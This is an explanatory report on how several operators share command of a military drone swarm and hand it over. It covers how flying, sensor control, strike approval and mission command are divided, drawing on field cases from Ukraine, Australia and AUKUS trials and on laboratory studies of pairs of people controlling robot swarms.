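# Shared Command and Handover of a Drone Swarm Among Several Operators

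## What does it mean for several people to command one swarm?

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate among themselves and can take orders as a group. An operator is a person who gives those orders. The equipment from which the operator sends them, and receives the drones' data, is a control station. It can be anything from a handheld device to a network of consoles, and AviationHunt's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft System (RPAS)* notes that it may sit in a building or aboard a vehicle, ship or aircraft. (Civil aviation uses one of these words differently. In ICAO's *Frequently Used Terms*, a glossary from the UN agency for civil aviation, the "operator" is the person or organisation that runs the flight operation, and the human at the controls is the "remote pilot".)

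Several people often have a say in what the same drones do, although manufacturers tend to present a swarm as controlled by one person. One person may plan the routes while another points the cameras, and someone who operates no controls may decide whether to attack. Control can also pass between stations or military units during a flight. People then need to know whose orders count, and someone has to answer for a strike afterward.

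### What makes a group of drones a swarm

*Defining the Swarm* (2022), from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, proposed defining a swarm as a formation of multiple entities that display coordinated behaviour towards an objective. NATO had no official definition at the time. The proposed definition requires at least two drones and sets no maximum distance between them. It deliberately leaves out how the coordination comes about, because an observer watching a swarm approach cannot tell.

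That suits people defending against a swarm better than people commanding one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists takes a stricter view of swarm robotics, in which the machines must interact and respond to their surroundings. The drones in the light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang were not a swarm by that test, since each flew a programmed pattern without interacting with its neighbours. They would arguably pass the looser NATO test. The stricter view is more useful for command. UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that interaction between machines can produce collective behaviour that affects how humans can command the whole. Some designs may not even allow an operator to control an individual drone, according to the Joint Air Power Competence Centre.

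Nobody can fly dozens of drones by joystick, so operators give broader orders, such as an area to search, a task to carry out or a formation to hold. RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a 2026 guest commentary by Richard Drake for the British defence think tank, gives examples such as investigating a track or acting as a decoy at a given place. Software then handles routine navigation and keeps the drones out of one another's way. How much the software decides depends on the design. War on the Rocks' *Commanding the Swarm* describes commanders who write a detailed plan and let the swarm adapt it, commanders who set only a broad task, and controllers who adjust the goals or preferences of individual drones to produce a certain behaviour.

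Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer divides the work of combat between an operator and the drones. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) reported that the operator marks a search area and gives the order to attack. One drone then scouts, identifies the target and plots a route. The others attack, and their software controls the moment of release. The company's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, explained in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025) that the drones can also exchange targets and match payloads to them. If one drone fails, the rest take over its tasks. The swarms were small, typically three to eight drones, with tests of up to 25, according to The Decoder.

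### Four powers over the same drones

"Controlling" a swarm lumps together at least four powers, and one person or several may hold them.

The first is flying the drones, which with a swarm usually means setting routes or areas and only rarely steering. The second is directing their sensors, or choosing what to observe with the cameras and radars. On an ordinary drone, one person often does both. Airbus (2026) describes current practice as one dedicated operator per aircraft, who steers it, controls its payload and monitors the flight screen. The two tasks can still conflict, because the safest route past a target may give the camera a poor view of it.

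Engagement authority, the right to approve the use of force against a target, is another separate power, and its holder need not fly anything. When the holder gives approval matters as much as who the holder is, and the reports about Swarmer leave some doubt about the timing. The Decoder reports that the operator authorises an attack after the drones have identified a target. Ukrainska Pravda's wording could also describe an order that the operator gives beforehand, for the drones to carry out once they locate the target. An operator who gives an order beforehand approves an attack on whatever the software identifies as a target inside the area, rather than on a particular target.

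Finally, commanding the mission means deciding what the drones are there to do and when to change the plan or call it off. Civil aviation has a similar concept called "operational control", which ICAO's *Manual on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)* defines as authority over starting, continuing, diverting or ending a flight. The manual defines the remote pilot separately, as someone with duties essential to operating the aircraft.

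A force that splits these powers has to make sure everyone knows who has which. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff say that a shared understanding of authorities, up and down the chain of command and across partner forces, is key to carrying out a mission. This advice is about military operations in general, but it applies strongly to a swarm, because two people's orders may reach the same drone within seconds of each other.

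### Sharing control and passing it on

Shared command means that two or more people hold authority over the same swarm at the same time. Handover is the transfer of control over a drone or a subgroup (a part of the swarm under one operator or on one task) from one operator, station or unit to another. ICAO defines handover more narrowly, as passing piloting control from one remote pilot station to another. That definition covers neither a change of person at the same console nor a transfer of the power to approve a strike.

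Either can happen without the other. A crew with Swarmer's software has shared command and needs no handover. Three people run a mission that used to take nine, according to Defense One: a navigator, a mission planner and a drone operator. All three shape what the same drones do, and no drone has to change hands for that to work. (Defense One does not say which of the three can overrule the others.)

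The clearest recent case of a handover without shared command involves a single aircraft, not a swarm. In December 2025 Boeing (2025) announced that its MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed aircraft, had shot down a target drone over Woomera, South Australia. The MQ-28 and two crewed aircraft, an E-7A Wedgetail surveillance aircraft and an F/A-18F fighter, took off from separate places. Once they were airborne, an operator aboard the E-7A took "custodianship" of the MQ-28. The F/A-18F identified and tracked the target and shared the data. The authorisation to fire came from the E-7A, and *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, attributes it to the same custodian.

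Control moved in flight, and afterwards the E-7A's crew both oversaw the drone and had authority over its missile. In these accounts, the fighter's crew supplied data but gave no orders. Boeing does not say who controlled the MQ-28 before the E-7A's crew did, or what the two sides exchanged to make the transfer. The case shows that a handover can precede a live shot, but not how to hand over a dozen drones that are coordinating with a dozen others.

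### Why more than one person is involved

Some of the reasons for sharing command predate swarms. Different phases of a flight call for different skills. ISO (2020), the international standards body, uses the term "aerodrome pilot" for a specialist who knows a particular landing site, hands over the aircraft a few minutes after take-off, and may take over another aircraft for landing. Long flights also require rest, so the ICAO manual provides for a relief pilot who takes over from the pilot-in-command during cruise. A swarm can also demand more attention than one person can give, and War on the Rocks suggests splitting the human tasks when that happens.

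Radio range is a harder limit. A drone that has to fly beyond one station's reach needs a relay or a second station closer to it. According to AviationHunt, very long international flights may use several stations, even in different countries, though only one controls the aircraft at a time. A drone can also lose its link to the station that controls it because of interference or changes in how radio waves travel, as described in a conference document from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Under the Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2024), a break in communication is only an "interruption", not a lost link, until it exceeds a set decision time.

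In war, operators are also targets. Their antennas and radio signals give them away, so Drake's commentary for RUSI recommends spreading control stations out and moving them often. *SwarmMaster Droneteaming*, from the French company Thales, advertises a system whose data link is not permanently on, to protect the operator. Neither measure is certain to work, so someone else has to be able to take over the drones when an attack kills an operator or destroys a station. Otherwise, the drones are left with their software's fallback behaviour.

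Separate units also work together in the field. In May 2026 the Spanish Navy and Airbus (2026) linked a patrol vessel, a helicopter and two types of drone in a trial at Rota, passing real-time drone control and imagery between them. The ship's combat station received information from far beyond the range of the ship's own sensors. When several crews can see through the same drone, more than one of them may want to direct it.

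### What "one operator, many drones" leaves out

Most of the systems that companies and governments announced in 2026 are meant to let one operator control many vehicles, which is simpler than shared command. In January the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) offered up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's plain-language instructions into tasks for a fleet of unmanned vehicles. By November the US Department of War was describing the software as a way for one operator to direct a mixed fleet, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), but the results of the challenge were not yet public. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reported that SwarmMaster, which is also meant for a single operator, had begun flight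 trials. The Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics said that it had demonstrated single-operator control, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*. Ukraine already flies cargo this way at the front, as the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes.

Having one operator control many drones does save training time. RUSI's commentary puts the training of one operator for a traditional remotely piloted weapon at three to four weeks, a heavy burden when thousands of drones each need their own operator. But the slogan is a ratio of people at the controls to drones in the air, and is easily misread as a count of everyone involved. The same commentary puts the number of people behind a single older military drone at up to 150 to 200, including maintenance, piloting and targeting crews. Even its argument for one operator describes "a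 small team" coordinating the drones that find, confirm, strike and jam.

Thales' *AI-Driven Swarm Control* describes avoiding reliance on a single operator. It assigns the design of the manoeuvre to a "tactical leader", who may or may not be the person at the station. The MQ-28 test also needed an armament team on the ground. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) quoted one of the team's technicians, Sergeant James Howitt, on the new procedures for lifting a missile onto an aircraft that sits much lower than a Super Hornet.

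Leaving loaders out of the slogan doesn't affect the question of command, because they hold none of the four powers. But leaving out the mission commander, the person who approves strikes and the operator who takes over at the end of a shift does affect it. These people matter more as each operator controls more drones. If an operator with 24 drones drops out, all 24 need a new operator at once.

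### An invented example

In an invented mission, Station A controls a swarm of 24 drones, close to the largest number that Swarmer had reportedly tested. One of the station's two operators sets the routes and the other directs the sensors. The mission commander holds engagement authority but does not fly any drones. This is already shared command, because three people hold different powers over the same drones.

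During the mission, 12 of the drones pass to station B, which belongs to a forward unit closer to the search area. Station A's two operators keep the other 12. Station B now sets the routes and directs the sensors of its own subgroup. The forward unit can steer a drone to a target and watch the target, but it must still ask the commander for approval to strike unless the commander has delegated engagement authority. If the two subgroups keep coordinating after the handover, an order from station B to its 12 drones can change what station A's 12 do next.

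## How do operators divide a swarm among themselves?

The invented mission with 24 drones used two divisions. Station A's two operators and the commander divided the work by function, so that routes, sensors and strike approval each had one person in charge. Stations A and B divided the drones by subgroup, with each station running its own 12. Operators can also work from a common pool, where no operator is assigned particular drones. Whoever is free takes the next drone that needs attention, or the next request from troops on the ground.

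The amount of work operators have to divide depends on how much the software handles. Two systems that one person can run alone give an idea of what is left for people to do.

### The work that software leaves to people

In November 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine described a technology it calls multi-drone control, which units at the front use to deliver cargo. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software calculates a route for every drone in the group so that they don't collide. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area without GPS. The operator sees them all in a single interface, switches between them with one click, and flies by hand only in the final minutes.

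One person can hand-fly only one drone at a time, so staggered take-offs help by spreading out the arrivals, though the ministry does not give this as the reason for them. An operator who takes over at the end still needs a working link, so the ministry's claim that the drones are invulnerable to electronic warfare because they fly without GPS is surely too strong.

The ministry does not give the number of drones per operator. As evidence of success, it says that one battalion, the "Da Vinci Wolves", doubled its cargo deliveries within a month. It's hard to tell how much of that came from the software without knowing how many drones and operators the battalion had before and after. According to InternetUA's *Групове керування дронами* (2026), a regional recruitment office added that the technology puts less load on operators, but the office has an obvious interest in saying so and offered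 no measurements.

In January 2025 the Swedish defence minister, Pål Jonson, said that a single soldier could control up to 100 small multicopters in Sweden's swarm for ground troops (Jennings, *Sweden to field fast-tracked ‘swarming drone' capability, says defence minister*). The demonstration video showed 10 (Gosselin-Malo, 2025, *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops*). A spokesperson for Saab, which helped to design the control software, said that the drones carry different sensors and payloads and that one operator can assign tasks to one or more swarms, for instance from a mobile phone. When the developers showed the swarm at the Arctic Strike 25 exercise in Älvdalen, Nordic Defence Sector repeated the figure of 100 but did not report how many flew.

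Gosselin-Malo also noted that small drones of this kind typically fly for only about 30 minutes. To keep 10 of them in the air continuously, a unit would have to land one and launch another every three minutes, or every 18 seconds with 100 drones. The operator with the phone may have little to do during each swap, but someone on the ground has to change the batteries.

Neither the Ukrainian nor the Swedish system has two operators sharing a group of drones, as their developers and users describe them. A second operator could take some of the final approaches in the Ukrainian system or run another swarm in the Swedish one.

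More automation can move the human work earlier in the mission. *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* (Prus, 2026) relays an announcement by the software company Auterion that one operator had commanded three drones to destroy three targets at a range in Florida on 13 January 2026. The strikes were simultaneous, so the operator can hardly have flown each drone to its target by hand. If the software flies all the final approaches, someone has to check and approve three targets before the drones reach them.

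### Dividing by function

The three-person crews that use Swarmer's software for Ukrainian strikes divide their work by function. A Ukrainian officer cited by Ukraine's Arms Monitor says their unit typically flies three drones this way, commonly one for reconnaissance and two to attack a trench. The unit therefore usually has one person per drone, but the software still saves people because the same mission used to take nine.

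The operator has the clearest job of the three, marking the search area and ordering the attack. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, write that the operator also confirms the target and makes the final decision to engage. However, they help develop Swarmer's software, and they are describing an imagined, typical command centre rather than a particular mission. Defense One lists the navigator and the planner without explaining what they do. Presumably the planner prepares the mission before take-off and the navigator follows its progress, but crews may well split the work differently.

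It is also unclear how often such crews fly a real swarm. Swarmer's founder told Defense One in 2025 that Ukrainians had conducted more than 70,000 operations with the software, and Fink and Westlake put the figure above 100,000 a year later. Yet The Decoder, citing Ukrainian sources, counted only a little over a hundred coordinated attack missions. The company is probably counting every flight its software supported, including single-drone flights. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* describes current technology as one operator with several platforms, and finds that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. Three-person crews seem to exist but to be uncommon.

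The US Air Force has tried the same division with much larger aircraft. *AFSOC Flies 3 Reapers With One Crew In Shift Towards Near-Peer Conflict* (Roza, 2024) reports that a standard crew of one pilot and one sensor operator controlled three MQ-9 Reapers on 6 December 2023. If the crew kept its usual roles, the pilot flew all three aircraft and the sensor operator looked through all three sets of cameras. If two Reapers' cameras picked up something at the same moment, the sensor operator would have to handle both, while the pilot might have nothing to do.

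Operators can also assign functions to different drones. Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit that flies heavy bombers, has separate pilots for reconnaissance and for strikes. Its deputy commander for unmanned systems development, who goes by Yuriy-Phoenix, described the routine in LB.ua's *How UAV pilot training has evolved over four years of war* (2026). A reconnaissance pilot may spend three hours flying out and searching for vehicle tracks and camouflaged positions. The pilot confirms a target and sends its coordinates, and a strike crew attacks while the reconnaissance drone makes its hour-long flight home. The strike crew then sends back a livestream or photos of the result.

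In this arrangement, the strike pilots have nowhere to fly until reconnaissance finds a target, and their drones can't wait in the air for long. Yuriy-Phoenix said of the reconnaissance and strike pilots that "you can't say who's in charge here". He meant it as praise for their teamwork, but a force that shares command of a swarm needs to decide who is in charge before two of its pilots disagree.

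The Australian missile firing of December 2025 shows how far apart people with different functions can be, though it involved a single MQ-28 and so is no guide to running a swarm. The operator who had custody of the drone was aboard the E-7A, the crew that tracked the target flew in a fighter, and the technicians who loaded the missile were on the ground. One technician, Sergeant James Howitt, told the Australian Department of Defence that he was used to working with a pilot and doing checks in the cockpit. The MQ-28 has no cockpit, so if the crew in control needs to know about a problem with the weapon, someone has to report it to another aircraft.

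Most of the detail about who did what comes from the manufacturer. The department's account confirms the E-7A and the loading team, but omits the fighter's part and does not name the person who authorised the shot.

Operators who divide a swarm by function have to talk constantly about the same drones. The sensor operator asks for a better angle, and the person who sets the routes warns of a turn that will spoil the picture. Whoever approves strikes needs to know where the target is, why the crew thinks it is a target, how old the information is and which drone would attack. That person then has to send back the approval with any limits, such as an expiry time. Each extra drone adds more messages for the same two or three people to handle.

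If one of them drops out, every drone loses that function at once. Without a sensor operator, the 12 drones that stayed with station A would keep flying, but nobody would be choosing where to point their sensors. Cross-training is the usual remedy. Euromaidan Press visited a Ukrainian interceptor team made up of a pilot, a navigator and a sapper, who assembles the drone, attaches the explosive charge, carries the drone to the launch point and arms it on command. The three trainees were each learning all three jobs so that any of them could fill a gap, although two people would then be doing the work of three. Cross-training doesn't help when the person who approves strikes is missing. A sensor operator may know how to judge a target and still have no right to approve an attack on it, so the force has to name a deputy in advance.

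### Dividing by subgroup

Dividing a swarm by subgroup reduces conversation among operators, because one person makes most of the decisions about any given drone. Soldiers from Australia, Britain and the United States did something similar in 2026 by dividing the terrain among operators at the Army Warfighting Experiment, a three-week trial on Salisbury Plain in England. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026), operators received areas to search and mission profiles, and launched up to six drones at a time, compared with two in earlier exercises. Lance Corporal Kai Smith, an Australian drone operator, said that the software then divided each sector among the drones, which scanned it and sent images back to a device on the ground.

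The operators still have to agree on where one area ends and the next begins, and on who may fly across the line and at what height. When a vehicle drives from one area into another, the first operator has to pass on its position and what it seems to be, and both have to know who is following it from then on. Otherwise they may both follow it, or neither may. The drones also need to exchange data, which can overload the network. Ukrainian officers said this happened early on with Swarmer's drones, according to DroneXL (2025). Subgroups that exchange only a summary would strain the network less but coordinate more loosely.

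Work piles up when one area gets busy and the others stay quiet. Mass raids by Lasar's Group suggest how this happens. *One pilot, five bombers*, a Euromaidan Press article drawing on the Ukrainian defence outlet Oboronka, reported that these raids used to need a pilot for every bomber, but the unit now uses route-planning software to give one pilot up to five. Targets lie 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch site, a flight of more than 25 minutes. The pilot connects to each bomber in turn, for only a few minutes, to line up the strike.

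Suppose a pilot has five bombers and needs five minutes to line up each strike. None of the bombers has to wait if they arrive five minutes apart, but if all five arrive together, the last one waits 20 minutes over or near the target, draining its battery and giving the enemy time to shoot it down. A second pilot whose own five bombers are still on their way has nothing to do during this time, but could help only by taking over some of the first pilot's bombers, which means a handover at the busiest moment of the raid.

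In the Lasar's Group arrangement, the second pilot would also have to take over if the first dropped out, going from five bombers to ten. When an operator drops out, the rest of the swarm still has its operators, but the drones that operator controlled lose everything the operator did for them. Whoever takes them over needs to know where they are, how much battery and ammunition they have left, what they were doing and which strikes someone has already approved.

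Swarm software already solves a simpler version of this problem when it reassigns a failed drone's tasks, because those tasks are stored in the software. But an operator's suspicion that a truck is an ambulance may not be recorded anywhere unless the crew routinely writes such things down.

### Allied units sharing a swarm

According to the Australian department, the "shared command hub" in the Salisbury Plain experiment let the three partners exchange mission data and sensor information in near real time. Despite the hub's name, this description does not show that the three armies shared command of one swarm.

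The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) adds that information collected by a British swarm went to a British server, which passed it straight on to the American and Australian servers. The three nations spent the first two weeks planning and preparing, then took turns flying missions in the third to test how well their systems exchanged data. Neither army describes a soldier from one country giving orders to another country's drones. The nations shared the information their drones collected, but each seems to have kept control of its own drones.

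The three countries had to agree in advance on what a swarm may and may not do, which the British team compared to giving orders to a soldier. They also exchanged the AI models that pick out targets. Hing-Wah Kwok, of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, described retraining models in the field and rapidly swapping them with partners. An operator might then see targets marked by a model that another army changed the day before, and would need to know about the change even though no drone had changed hands.

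The Spanish naval trial at Rota went further in one respect, because control of drones passed between units, but those units all belonged to one country's navy. No well-documented trial has yet involved neighbouring or allied units dividing a single swarm and giving orders to each other's part of it. The British Army plans a much bigger experiment for 2027 that will combine real and virtual drones to reach the size of a swarm in combat.

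### Working from a common pool

Drawing from a common pool of drones lets an idle operator help a busy one. For example, two operators might have 12 drones each, and five drones in the first operator's subgroup might need two minutes of attention each at the same time. The fifth drone waits eight minutes if the operators keep to their own subgroups, but four if they share a pool. The advantage disappears when both subgroups are equally busy, and it shrinks if the second operator needs a minute or two to work out what an unfamiliar drone's camera is showing.

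The British trial of about 2021 may have worked a little like this. *Swarming drones concept flies closer to reality*, a release from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, described 20 fixed-wing drones of five types, with six types of payload, flying at RAF Spadeadam in Cumbria. Three operators in one mobile command system managed the whole swarm while analysing what the payloads collected. Airforce Technology gives the same numbers and names the five types, all from Blue Bear, which led the industry team.

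Dstl does not describe how the three divided the work. The phrase "managed the entire swarm" suggests that they did not each take seven or so drones, but one of them could still have handled all the routes and another all the payload analysis. The drones flew more than 220 sorties in two weeks, which would be only about 11 flights of the full swarm if all 20 flew every time. The trial is good evidence that three people can run 20 drones on a test range, but it does not help much in choosing between a pool and the alternatives.

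A pool of operators can cover more than one site only if they don't have to be where their drones take off. In April 2026, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that pilots had shot down targets with interceptor drones from hundreds and thousands of kilometres away, and that more than 10 manufacturers had built the technology into their systems. *Ukraine introduces remote control of interceptor drones from thousands of kilometres away* (Levytska, 2026) and *Ukraine first to scale remotely operated interceptor drones, defense minister says* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) both report this statement, so they amount to one source. Lasar's Group says that it launched its first aircraft remotely in May 2022.

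A pilot who is free in one region could therefore take an interceptor waiting in another, but remote control alone doesn't prove that Ukraine assigns its pilots that way. The launch sites still need people, including someone to do the sapper's job. Yevhen Lesin, of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade, warned that automated launches from ground robots take more people, according to Euromaidan Press.

The operators in a pool have to be interchangeable too. Yuriy-Phoenix told LB.ua that a bomber pilot who has never flown a first-person-view drone can control one within two hours. But the same officer complained about pilots who have flown one aircraft on one route for two years and know very little when given a different one. Lasar's Group now has four or five models with different communication systems. A pool drawn from all of these models would need pilots who had practised on each.

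Operators working in a pool most need a list they all trust. It has to show which drones need attention, how urgently, and who has already taken which. Without it, two operators may pick the same drone, or each may assume that the other has it. A person or software has to put the list in order, and this work piles up when many drones need attention at once. An operator who takes a drone off the list also needs a short account of what the previous operator was doing with it, and writing that account leaves the previous operator less time for the next drone.

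When an operator in a pool drops out, the others work through the list more slowly, but no block of drones loses its only operator. The drone that the missing operator was handling, though, still appears on the list as taken, so the others will leave it alone until someone notices that nobody is flying it.

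## What do experiments show about operators who share a swarm?

Sharing a common pool of drones or lending a few to a neighbour lets an idle operator help a busy one. Researchers have tested both, mostly with pairs of volunteers who controlled small wheeled robots, real or simulated. Sharing seldom clearly changed how much the pairs got done, but it did change how they worked and how evenly the work was divided between them. Most people who tried it liked it.

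### Lending robots to a partner

At the University of Sheffield, Miyauchi, Lopes and Gross (2023), in *Sharing the control of robot swarms among multiple human operators*, put 52 staff and students into random pairs and gave each pair a simulated swarm of 20 robots. Each person drove a lead robot around an arena four metres square, with only its camera view and no map. Each of the other robots followed one of the two leaders. Miyauchi's thesis, *Multi-Operator Control of Connectivity-Preserving Robot Swarms* (2024), gives the fullest account of the experiment.

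Tasks appeared at random places and needed 1, 3, 6, 9 or 12 followers, which had to stay there with their leader for 5 to 30 seconds. A finished task earned one point for each robot it needed. Every pair played two 10-minute rounds and could send each other robots in only one of them. In the other round, both leaders had to bring their groups to any task that was too big for one group.

Fourteen pairs sat close together and could talk. The other 12 pairs couldn't talk and didn't know who their partners were. In the sharing round, they asked for robots by pressing a button. The average scores were:

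| | Could send robots | Could not send robots |
|---|---|---|
| Could talk | 100.4 | 106.3 |
| Could not talk | 92.3 | 99.2 |

Pairs scored slightly less when they could share robots, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.11). Talking raised scores by about eight points, which is less likely to be chance (p = 0.03). The gain was nearly as big in the round without sharing, when partners couldn't ask each other for robots, so talking must have helped with something else, such as agreeing on where to meet. Knowing who their partner was may also have helped.

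With sharing, the robots travelled about 7% less, 10.4 metres instead of 11.1. The thesis defines this distance as the total for the whole swarm, but it is surely an average per robot, since each robot could have covered 48 metres in ten minutes. The two groups also stayed further apart, averaging 1.45 metres instead of 0.98, because their leaders could work on different tasks and send each other robots when either ran short.

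To explain why sharing didn't raise scores, Miyauchi points out that some robots had to form a chain between the groups to carry messages. When the groups moved apart, the chain took up more robots, leaving fewer for the tasks. Some participants also spent time waiting for borrowed robots or answering requests. The best performers chose tasks that needed about as many robots as they already had. Miyauchi suggests that sharing might have raised scores with a larger swarm, which is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

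Participants rated their workload at 3.59 on a seven-point scale with sharing and 3.31 without (p = 0.056). The thesis's conclusion that designers could add sharing without a significant effect on workload is generous, because the difference only just missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

Pairs of operators sent each other 23 to 25 robots per round on average, or about one every 25 seconds. Each transfer was a small handover, and it was unusually easy because the robots were identical and the new leader didn't need to know what an arriving robot had been doing.

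### How the chain carried requests

The simulated robots had no long-range radio. Each could reach only neighbours within 80 centimetres, so messages between the two operators had to hop from robot to robot. Miyauchi, Lopes and Groß (2022), in *Multi-Operator Control of Connectivity-Preserving Robot Swarms Using Supervisory Control Theory*, set out the rules for building the chain:

- When a group moves too far from the nearest robot outside it, the follower closest to that robot asks to leave the group and join the chain.
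- The leader accepts the first such request, so that only one follower leaves at a time. Once there is a chain, the robot at its end takes over this job.
- When the group comes back, the last robot in the chain is no longer needed and rejoins the group.

In the user study, an operator who needed three more robots entered that number and pressed "Request". The message travelled along the chain to the partner's screen. The partner decided how many robots to send, and those robots drove along the chain to the first operator's group. Some participants asked for one more robot than they needed, because a follower might leave to lengthen the chain while they waited.

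The silent pairs found ways around the slow exchange of requests. Miyauchi, Talamali and colleagues, in *Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, report that many of the highest-scoring pairs tried to anticipate each other's needs. One participant judged the size of a task from the area it covered and guessed how many robots to send. In some pairs, one person kept more robots and took the big tasks while the other did the small ones.

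Before the user study, Miyauchi tested the chain with simulated operators who sent each other one message per second. Between 97% and 98% of the messages arrived, with swarms of 20, 30 and 40 robots. The losses hardly matter for a status report that repeats every second, but a request sent only once may never arrive.

The chain also took up many robots. In the runs with 20 robots, nearly 11 were in the chain by the end. The arena in those runs had walls, and robots in the chain stood still. In the user study, they moved to keep the chain straight, which shortened it. With 30 robots, sending only the robots that a task needed, instead of moving the whole group, cut the wait for help from 164 seconds to 87 but shortened the whole mission by only 4%.

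Miyauchi, Talamali and colleagues later tried the system with real Pi-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. Two operators finished five tasks that each needed one to five robots in 2 minutes 29 seconds. The trial showed that people can share real robots through this interface, but the short-range radio between robots was still simulated. An overhead camera tracked the robots, and a central server relayed messages over Wi-Fi between any two that were close enough.

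### Fixed jobs and free ones

When operators divide a swarm by function, each has a fixed job, and one may end up with little to do. In *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, Patel and Pinciroli (2019) tested this with 28 students, who worked in pairs and used tablets to control eight real robots. The robots had to carry two objects across a room and then push them precisely into place.

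In one round, the first operator handled all the carrying and could only drag an object to a new position on the screen, leaving the robots to organise themselves around it. The second operator handled all the placing and could only control robots directly. In the other round, both operators could do either job, and could command single robots, command groups or move an object on the screen. If both gave orders to the same robot, it followed the later one.

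With fixed jobs, the operator who placed the objects was busier than the one who carried them in all 14 pairs. The paper doesn't say this directly, but its test statistic is the highest possible for 14 pairs. The less busy operator was easily distracted. When operators could choose their jobs, the pairs quickly settled on working in parallel, and whoever finished first often helped the other. Of the 28 participants, 25 preferred this arrangement.

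The median time was 10.6 minutes with fixed jobs and 7.9 when people could choose their jobs, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). If ten pairs had been faster with chosen jobs and four slower, the result would be about the same. People also had more ways to control the robots in the round where they chose their jobs, so the choice of job was not the only difference between the rounds. Patel and Pinciroli reply that people chose the same controls for each job anyway, so the fixed jobs must have made the difference. They are probably right that the fixed jobs divided the work unevenly, since the carrier had nothing else to do once the robots were carrying an object.

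The students could swap jobs after five minutes of practice, but a pilot and a sensor operator, like those who flew the three Reapers, would need far more training to swap.

### Seeing a partner's actions and talking about them

Two operators who are free to use any robot need to know what the other is doing. Patel and other researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute compared ways of giving operators this information, in experiments that used much the same game. Each pair of operators had eight minutes to move six objects to a goal with nine robots, and could score up to eight points. Each pair played four times, under different conditions.

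In *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021), Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues varied what 18 students saw on their tablets. One version showed no information about the robots or the partner. Another put labels on the robots and showed the partner's commands as they happened, but only for what the tablet's camera was pointing at. A third had panels around the edge of the screen, with icons for all the robots and objects and a list of the partner's last three actions. The fourth combined the second and third.

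All 18 participants ranked the combination first. It gave them the best understanding of what their partners were doing and why, but the labels alone gave the clearest view of what the robots were doing. An operator could also claim an object by tapping a lock, which then turned red on the partner's screen. These locks are a simple form of the list that operators working from a pool need.

A companion experiment, also with 18 students and real robots, compared talking with on-screen signals. In *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021), Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues let pairs talk and gesture, see each other's actions on the screen, do both or do neither. Again, all 18 ranked having both first. If they could have only one, 13 preferred talking. Talking helped them most to understand their partners' intentions, whereas on-screen signals made the robots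 seem more predictable. Pairs talked mainly at the start, to agree on a plan, and near the end, to coordinate the last few moves.

None of this changed their scores significantly. The researchers attribute this to learning, since pairs tended to score more in later games. In the experiment on displays, though, pairs who lost the on-screen information after playing with it scored the same or worse. The game may also have been too easy. Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli (2021), in *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction*, repeated both comparisons with 28 people who controlled simulated robots over the internet. Most teams earned all eight points before time ran out, so a better display could not have raised their scores.

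In Sheffield, by contrast, new tasks kept appearing and there was no maximum score, which may be why talking made a measurable difference. Participants also had only the view from their own robot's camera, so a partner could tell them about things they could not see.

### When one operator's picture lags

Two stations that share a swarm may have very different connections to it. Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli tested the effect of this by making operators' screens update less often. They first had 20 people work alone with screens that updated continuously or at intervals of up to 2.5 seconds. Work got slower and more tiring as the intervals grew, and two people gave up at the longest ones. For the main experiment, the researchers chose intervals of 0.25 seconds, which people hardly noticed, and 2.25 seconds, which clearly bothered them.

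The same 20 people then worked in pairs. Each pair tried all four combinations: both with the fast picture, both with the slow one, and each operator in turn with the slow one. They finished soonest when both had the fast picture, latest when both had the slow one, and in between when they had one of each. The operator with the slow picture understood less about what the robots were doing, trusted the system less and reported more effort.

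But that operator still understood the partner just as well. The researchers attribute this to the voice link between the two operators, which had no delay or loss. In a real operation, the jamming or damaged antenna that slows one operator's picture might also cut off the voice link, and that operator would then lose the best way to make up for the worse picture. The experiment slowed only the picture, so it can't show what happens when orders arrive late or not at all.

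The 20 participants disagreed about who should get the slower connection. Ten wanted the fast picture for themselves. Five would have taken the slow one to spare their partner, partly because they were confident they could handle it. Four preferred equal conditions even if both pictures were slow, and one liked the slow picture because it gave more time to think. If a unit lets its operators choose, the more deferential operator could easily end up with the slower picture.

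### Own robots or a common pool

Queueing theory predicts that robots wait much less for help when operators share them. *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey, 2014) treats robots that need help as customers and operators as the staff. Suppose robots call for help at random, a call takes one minute on average and each operator is busy 80% of the time. Under the standard assumptions, a robot that depends on its own operator waits four minutes on average. If either of two operators can answer, the average wait falls to about 1 minute 47 seconds.

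If each operator is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, the average wait in a pool of two is ρ/(1 + ρ) times the wait with separate operators. That is always less than half. But the formula assumes that either operator can deal with any robot equally fast, and that robots signal when they need help.

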